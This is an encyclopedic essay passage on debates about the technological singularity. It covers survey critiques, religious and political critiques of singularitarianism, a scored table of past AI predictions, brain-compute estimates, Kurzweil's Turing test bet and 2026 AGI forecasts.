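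Fisher and Severini also distrust the survey because of who answered it. About two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and people who think the question is silly are less likely to answer it. Fisher and Severini therefore suspect that the movement's assumptions influenced the results, which then looked like neutral science.

Going by the table, that worry applies more to the forecasts of an intelligence explosion than to the dates for high-level machine intelligence. AGI conference attendees and the most-cited authors differed by only ten years on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. But the attendees thought superintelligence would almost certainly follow within 30 years, while the most-cited authors gave it even odds. The views of 71 of the 100 most-cited authors are unknown because they did not reply.

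In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had been on the AAAI panel, asked senior AI researchers when they thought we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it in 1998. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 responded. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never.

Etzioni published this as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, but the survey doesn't quite show that. He didn't ask about threats, and "more than 25 years" covers any date from 2042 onward. Someone who agreed with the medians in the earlier survey, which put high-level machine intelligence in 2040 and superintelligence a couple of decades later, would have given the same answer as someone who expected superintelligence in the year 3000.

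### The "Singularity Controversy"

By then the dispute was partly about whether the singularity should be debated at all. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complained that critics of AI warnings were trying to make the debate look illegitimate. One American think tank, for example, had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, paid for the report himself, so it is one participant's account, not an official finding.

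Eden had tried to find out what the critics were attacking. He organised sessions on the singularity at European conferences on computing and philosophy in 2009 and 2010, and found that supporters disagreed even on whether it was an event or a period. He and three colleagues then edited a book, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), in which a known critic replied briefly to each essay. In 2016 he concluded, among other things, that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features:

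- *Acceleration:* Some quantity, such as computing power or economic output, grows faster and faster.
- *Discontinuity:* History reaches a turning point, beyond which we can't foresee events.
- *Superintelligence:* Minds appear that are so far beyond ours that intelligence tests no longer mean anything for them.

Defining the singularity by its features is more useful than listing nine meanings because critics can say which feature they reject. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of the book's contributors, accepted acceleration and superintelligence but rejected discontinuity. He argued that, on the scale of the universe, the step to superintelligence need not matter more than earlier steps to greater complexity.

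The definition doesn't fit the history neatly, though. The remark that Ulam remembered, which Eden quotes as the "canonical" statement of the discontinuity, doesn't mention superintelligence.

Eden also thought people were arguing about two different singularities. In one, machines become superintelligent and may destroy us. In the other, people merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. People who call the singularity a threat may therefore not disagree with those who call it humanity's greatest hope. He blamed films for adding a third version, in which hostile robots hunt people down. Most serious writers reject that story and worry instead about machines that are indifferent to us, as builders are to an anthill in the path of a motorway.

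### Is the singularity a religion?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed case for the comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with the Jewish and Christian writers of antiquity who expected the end of the world. He argued that both groups feel alienated from the world and from their weak bodies, and that both expect a new world to replace this one soon and expect to enter it in a purified form. For Moravec and Kurzweil, that form is a mind copied into a machine.

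Kurzweil makes the comparison with religion easy. As Fisher and Severini point out, he calls the singularity our "destiny" and describes the growth of order as the purpose of technological change. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini also mention resemblances to, and possibly a direct link with, the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. One contribution to Eden's book argues that belief in the singularity is "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith instead of evidence.

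The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't decide whether it is true. Johannes Kepler was looking for God's design when he worked out how the planets move, but astronomers still use his laws, and people can check them without sharing his religion. Similarly, Good didn't mention salvation in his argument, and anybody can examine whether each machine would improve on the last by enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

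That reply only defends claims that people can check, and nobody can check Kurzweil's statements about the meaning of the universe. The comparison with religion can also explain why so many people believe in the singularity. If someone badly wants to live for ever, their confidence that machines will soon make it possible is weak evidence, although they may still be right.

Fortnow, a sceptic, offered no argument for his belief that people are more than machines, so a believer in the singularity could fairly call that faith too.

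### Is it a political programme?

More recent critics have focused more on who gains from singularitarian beliefs than on the beliefs themselves. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made the best-known version of this charge in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of connected movements, with the E standing for Extropianism and the S for singularitarianism. In Fisher and Severini's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that this thinking owes less to science than to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and to a new form of eugenics. James O'Sullivan similarly argued in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025 that talk of superintelligence serves a political programme.

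Part of this criticism has a historical basis. The Extropians wanted to improve the human species, and some of the same people and ideas moved from their email list to the Singularity Institute and then to the AI companies. But an idea's origin in a movement or a religion is a poor guide to whether it is true. The political criticism is strongest when it concerns decisions. If a company tells a government that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the company can build it safely, it matters a great deal that the company would profit from being believed.

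Either side can easily make this kind of accusation against the other. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says people who warn about AI are either naive or opportunists, including executives who want regulations to keep out competitors. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and says he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

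A political critic need not dismiss superintelligence. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, takes it seriously and objects that researchers treat it as a purely technical problem, that of getting the machine to do what its makers want. He asks what would happen if they solved that problem and then left the machines to companies in a free market with almost no regulation. He starts from the earnings that companies keep and can use to grow:

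*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

Here *RE* is retained earnings and *F* is the value of what companies produce. Companies subtract wages (*w*) for their labour (*L*), then payments to investors (*i*) and wear and tear (*δ*) on their capital (*K*), and then taxes (*g*).

Companies that keep more can grow faster and push out the others, so over time the market favours whatever reduces the terms after the minus signs. Wages fall to the minimum that keeps people working, or to nothing if machines replace them. Surprisingly, *i* falls too, because a company that pays its owners will lose to one that has no owners to pay. In the end even the rich get nothing.

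Pueyo gets this result by assuming that governments put up almost no resistance, and heavy taxes on companies would change it. Still, he shows that a machine could do exactly what its company wanted and leave nearly everybody worse off, a possibility that a purely technical account of safety would miss.

### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini give the most general explanation of why the two sides rarely persuade each other. They call one camp transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and the other sceptics. They argue that the two camps differ mainly over how history works, and much less over the technology. Each side has to answer three questions, and in their view science can't settle any of them:

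- Can a machine be intelligent, and could we tell if it was?
- How far ahead can anybody sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation keep speeding up, stay roughly steady or slow down?

They describe the third question as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. If new obstacles appear faster than people can find ways round them, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady. If each innovation makes the next one easier to find, there is a singularity.

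Kurzweil and Modis argued for years over much of the same data, which Kurzweil read as an exponential curve and Modis as the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about when the curve would level off. Neither could prove the other wrong, because the two curves look alike until growth starts to slow.

Forecasts based on S-curves can be as wrong as forecasts of continued growth. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, though he presented the figure as a rough illustration. Use in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent.

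People who might otherwise agree differ on the second question. The last chapter of Boden's short introduction to AI is about the singularity, and most of it lists obstacles. She thinks long-range predictions are hardly worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years. Both refuse to predict as far ahead as a singularity, so neither has to show that one is impossible.

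Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts that run from the Big Bang to 2045, but they go too far in saying that evidence can't settle these questions. Researchers can measure whether AI makes the next improvement in AI easier to find, at least for the next few years. Fisher and Severini also count Searle as an opponent of the intelligence explosion because, they say, he thought only biology could produce intelligence. But his argument was about understanding, so it doesn't rule out an explosion, which requires only ability.

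Fisher and Severini's most practical point is that believing AGI is inevitable makes it more likely, because companies and governments that believe this will race to get there first, as Vinge predicted. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They want historians and philosophers to join the debate, and blame universities for having ignored it for so long.

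### "Singularity" goes out of fashion and comes back

After about 2012, many people who still held the ideas stopped using the word "singularity". The Singularity Institute sold its name and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a company that had been running courses in Silicon Valley since 2009. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of its older papers now have the new name on the cover and the old one in the text.

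Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did most to establish its title as the replacement for "singularity". He rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied on expert surveys instead, including his own with Müller. "Superintelligence" refers to a kind of machine and implies no view of history, so a cautious academic could use it without seeming to predict the end of the world. Companies adopted "AGI" as their word for what they were trying to build, but it didn't gain respect everywhere. In 2024 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that people in public debates tended to treat AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while engineers at the big companies were pursuing it in earnest.

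Fisher and Severini think the old assumptions remain, though the words have changed. Their examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2021 promised "Moore's Law for everything" and a future that was both "unimaginably great" and unstoppable. Altman's promise is close to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, though it doesn't use the word "singularity".

Altman revived the word in June 2025 with his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nobody outside can see. Vinge had used the same image to say that nobody could know what came next, but Altman goes on to describe what he expects in the following years, when "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" and people carry on with their lives.

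In January 2026 Musk went further and posted that we had entered the singularity. As Vinge used the term, that would mean minds greater than ours already existed.

The White House has adopted the term "superintelligence". In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls and outside auditors at companies that already sell AI. In the accord, the term seems to mean the most advanced part of the industry, whether or not any of its machines yet outperforms people in virtually every domain.

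## How have the early predictions turned out?

Forecasters have been much better at predicting the speed and price of computers than at predicting AI. In the table below, every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed was wrong. The dates Vinge and Kurzweil predicted have not yet passed.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from the record of old forecasts and found many too vague to mark right or wrong. In an earlier study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) looked up many of the best-known AI predictions in context. Much of the wording of the early predictions in the table comes from that study.

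| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Specific enough to score? | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | An average interrogator will have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes | About 2000 | Yes | Missed, but language models have since done it |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1968 | Yes | 29 years late |
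| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1968 | Partly, since people can disagree about "important" | About 28 years late |
| Simon, 1960, repeated in 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Yes | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine this century | 2000 | Yes | Didn't happen |
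| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | Barely | Missed on any ordinary reading |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | In three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Yes | Missed, if he said it |
| Moravec, 1988 | Hardware as powerful as a brain will cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030 | 2010 and 2030 | Yes, using his figure for the brain | Both met early |
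| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years | 2038 | Partly | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2005 to 2030 | Partly | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | 2029 | Yes, because of a bet | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" | 2045 | Only the computing power | Open |

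### How optimistic were the founders?

Simon announced the chess and theorem predictions in a talk in 1957 and published them with Newell the next year. Computers achieved both within seven months of each other, using programs that could do little else. In October 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s, and in May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

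People usually quote Simon's line about "any work" as a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser is less sure that it was one, because the line comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. Simon expected people to keep operating earth-moving equipment, solving some loosely defined problems and doing work that depends on meeting others face to face, because machines would have the smallest advantage in those jobs.

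Simon's prediction was wrong even in context. He could consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still do some of them. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary, for example, may still leave the typing to him because her time is worth more in court. But Simon said machines would be able to do every job within twenty years, and they weren't. His guess about which jobs would be hard to automate has proved much more accurate.

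Minsky's 1970 quotation is the most extreme of the early predictions and the least reliable. The journalist Brad Darrach attributed it to him in *Life* magazine, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it and later said Darrach had made it up. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months without help, although the robot could barely get along a straight corridor. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, still lists the quotation as Minsky's.

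It is hard to establish what Minsky thought in 1970. He later recalled agreeing with McCarthy that AI would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest such remark Muehlhauser could find from either man dates from 1977. The 1967 prediction is certainly Minsky's, so we know he was optimistic without relying on Darrach's account.

Good kept changing his date. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that such a machine would start an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His 1965 prediction was only that the machine was more likely than not, so he could have been unlucky rather than wrong about the odds.

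These predictions are famous because they were bold, and they may not represent the field. Muehlhauser thinks hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but the vast majority of early papers gave no date for human-level AI. Researchers who doubted it was close had less reason to write about it. Others were openly uncertain. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for perhaps 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that this period might last 10 years or 500.

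The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. Researchers who later searched for individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, two of them by Moravec. All three extended the trend in computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

### How fast is a brain?

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and engineers had written programs that did a similar job. In a 1998 version of the calculation, he reasoned as follows:

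1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Matching the whole brain should therefore take about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

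Kurzweil counted connections instead. In 1999 he assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second at every connection:

10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 200 = 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second

Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the brain's job, and had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina. Kurzweil instead counted everything the connections between neurons do, whether or not a well-written program would need to copy it.

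| Estimate | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Those at Vinge's 1992 workshop who suspected that single neurons compute a great deal | Up to about 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, for simulating the electrical activity of neurons in detail | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, for simulating single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

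The workshop figure assumes the largest computers of 1992 did about 10<sup>11</sup> calculations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to copy a particular brain, but matching that brain's abilities may take far less.

As with Kurzweil's date for the singularity, even large errors in the estimates matter fairly little if computing power doubles every year. The factor of 200 between Moravec's 1998 estimate and Kurzweil's changes the predicted date by less than eight years, and the factor of a billion between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> changes it by about thirty.

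### Why the hardware wasn't enough

Moravec's hardware forecast came true early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer out of 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million, and it did just over 10<sup>13</sup> calculations a second. In 2017 a $700 graphics card had about the same peak speed. Japan's K computer passed 10<sup>16</sup> in 2011, close to Kurzweil's figure for the brain. But nobody knew how to write a program that would make any of these machines as intelligent as a person.

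*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) explains this by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind is progress that follows from enough work and money, such as making transistors smaller, and people can predict it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, and nobody can predict when it will come. A forecast that AI will arrive when computers match the brain treats the whole problem as grind. The forecaster should therefore show that no new ideas are needed, but Armstrong and Sotala found that many had not. In a companion study of timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) similarly thought it easier to predict how much computing a dollar will buy than which technical solution people will find.

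Finding a program can also take far more computing than running it. OpenAI used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations to train GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. A computer as fast as the brain, by Moravec's 1998 estimate, would have needed about 100 years to do them. By the same estimate, a person's brain does about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations in its first 20 years, a fifth as many, but it starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

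Vinge expected the software to involve many false starts, so he thought machines would become self-aware only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also gave a range of years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years.

The hardware forecasters were right that computing power mattered. Neural networks, an old idea, began to beat other methods at recognising pictures in 2012, when researchers could train them on cheap graphics cards. Moravec was right about the price of computing, but he couldn't predict from that when someone would find a method that made good use of computing power.

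### What studies of forecasts found

Michie's 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists is the earliest known survey of when experts expected human-level AI. Twenty-seven per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. The first period ended in 1992 and the second in 2022. Unless the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that year, counts as an adult intelligence, only the group that expected it to take more than 50 years can still be right. That group was also the largest, which doesn't fit the common view that the field was too optimistic.

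Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the middle of any range. The predicted dates were often 50 years apart, and 34 of the 95 were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

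Predicting AI in about twenty years suits a forecaster because the date is close enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that nobody will check it for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die, so that it can save them. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

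Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently mistaken a column about how people reached their predictions for one showing who was an expert. Several people, including Kurzweil and Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

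Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' backgrounds:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So a forecaster's background does matter, though the numbers in each group are small. People working on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The clustering remains after the correction, but it may reflect who ended up in the database more than forecasters in general. According to Muehlhauser, about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in a version of this collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

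Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to check. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey in which AI researchers predicted when various milestones would become feasible. AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and computer code, and more slowly in robotics and game playing. He thought this was slight evidence that the researchers could tell which areas would progress fastest.

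Kurzweil says that 86 per cent of his predictions come true, according to RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a case study. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged the book's predictions for 2009. About 43 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". That is a respectable score for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, but it is half of what Kurzweil claims, which shows why forecasters shouldn't judge their own predictions.

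### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is unusually easy to score because he bet on it. His opponent is Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, and the stake is $20,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. The winner chooses a charity to receive the money. The rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than Turing's five minutes:

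1. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
3. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

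Kurzweil wins only if the computer passes both tests by the end of 2029. The ranking test is harder than it looks, because even a real person in the computer's place could rank below the other three.

The best evidence so far is an experiment first reported in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. If interrogators couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the machine half the time. With suitable prompts, three AI systems were chosen at least half the time. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that GPT-4.5 was chosen 73 per cent of the time after the researchers told it to play a particular character. Interrogators therefore identified it correctly only 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast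 for 2000.

A smaller experiment in Finland had a similar result. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

These results do not win Kurzweil the bet. An interrogator can ask only a handful of questions in five minutes, while a judge with two hours can teach the candidate a new game, or return to a story from the first ten minutes and look for contradictions. The choice of prompt also made a large difference, and a persona that convinces judges in a short chat may not convince them in a long one. But the models in Jones and Bergen's experiment are already old, and Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to find a better one. Forecasters gave him an 85 per cent chance in a 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an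 AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

Kurzweil could win the bet and still be wrong about what passing the Turing test shows. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that passing would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*). Jones and Bergen more cautiously say their results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence. As with chess, a machine may reach the milestone without the general ability that people expected to come with it.

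Vinge predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence but didn't say how anyone would recognise it. AI systems in 2026 already outdo people at many tasks but fail at others that people find easy. If this is still the case in 2030, readers could disagree about whether his prediction came true.

### The newest forecasts

Forecasters in 2026 still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts. It used a demanding definition of AGI as an AI that does better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions, in 2047.

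These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80 per cent. If we account for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI becomes more likely than not is somewhat later than 2050.

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to transform its own development within years. One of the main milestones it forecasts is an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Such an AI might still be a poor teacher or negotiator, so it could arrive long before AGI as the institute defines it. The Metaculus medians of 2028 and 2032 for the two lists of tests are based on still other definitions.

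Different definitions can't explain the whole disagreement. If an AI took over the programming at an AI company in 2030, it or its successors would still be 20 years from mastering the other professions, going by the median expert's date. The AI Futures Project expects such an AI to speed up AI research so much that mastery of the other professions would follow quickly. This is Good's argument, and the two groups disagree partly about how well it works.

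### Do the old failures count against the new forecasts?

Until a technology is built, every forecast of its arrival that has come due has failed, so the failed forecasts of human-level AI don't show that later ones will fail too. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. A list of failed predictions about flying machines would have been long in 1902, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict the flight the next year.

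The failed predictions are better evidence about how much to trust confident forecasts. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, yet Simon was wrong by about three decades even on chess, a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. An expert who predicts a single year for something much harder to define deserves less trust than one who gives a wide range.

Today's forecasters have years of measurements of what AI can do, which Simon lacked. The research group METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and the AI Futures Project thinks this length doubles about every four months. Moravec also had an excellent trend, in computing power, and it continued, but he wrongly assumed that enough computing power would soon bring intelligence. Forecasters who extend a trend in test results make a similar assumption if they suppose that a system with high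 enough scores can do the work the tests represent. The trend itself may also stop, as von Foerster's population trend did.

Sceptics have made mistakes as well. Kurzweil recalls that when he first predicted 2029, in 1999, Stanford held a conference at which the experts thought it would take a hundred years. That is his own account, but few of those experts would have expected a machine to win a five-minute Turing test by 2025. Based on recent benchmark results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

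Changes in a forecast over time are also informative. Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his date by 16 years, so his machine was eight years further away in 1970 than in 1962. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test was 30 years away when he chose it and is now just over three years away.
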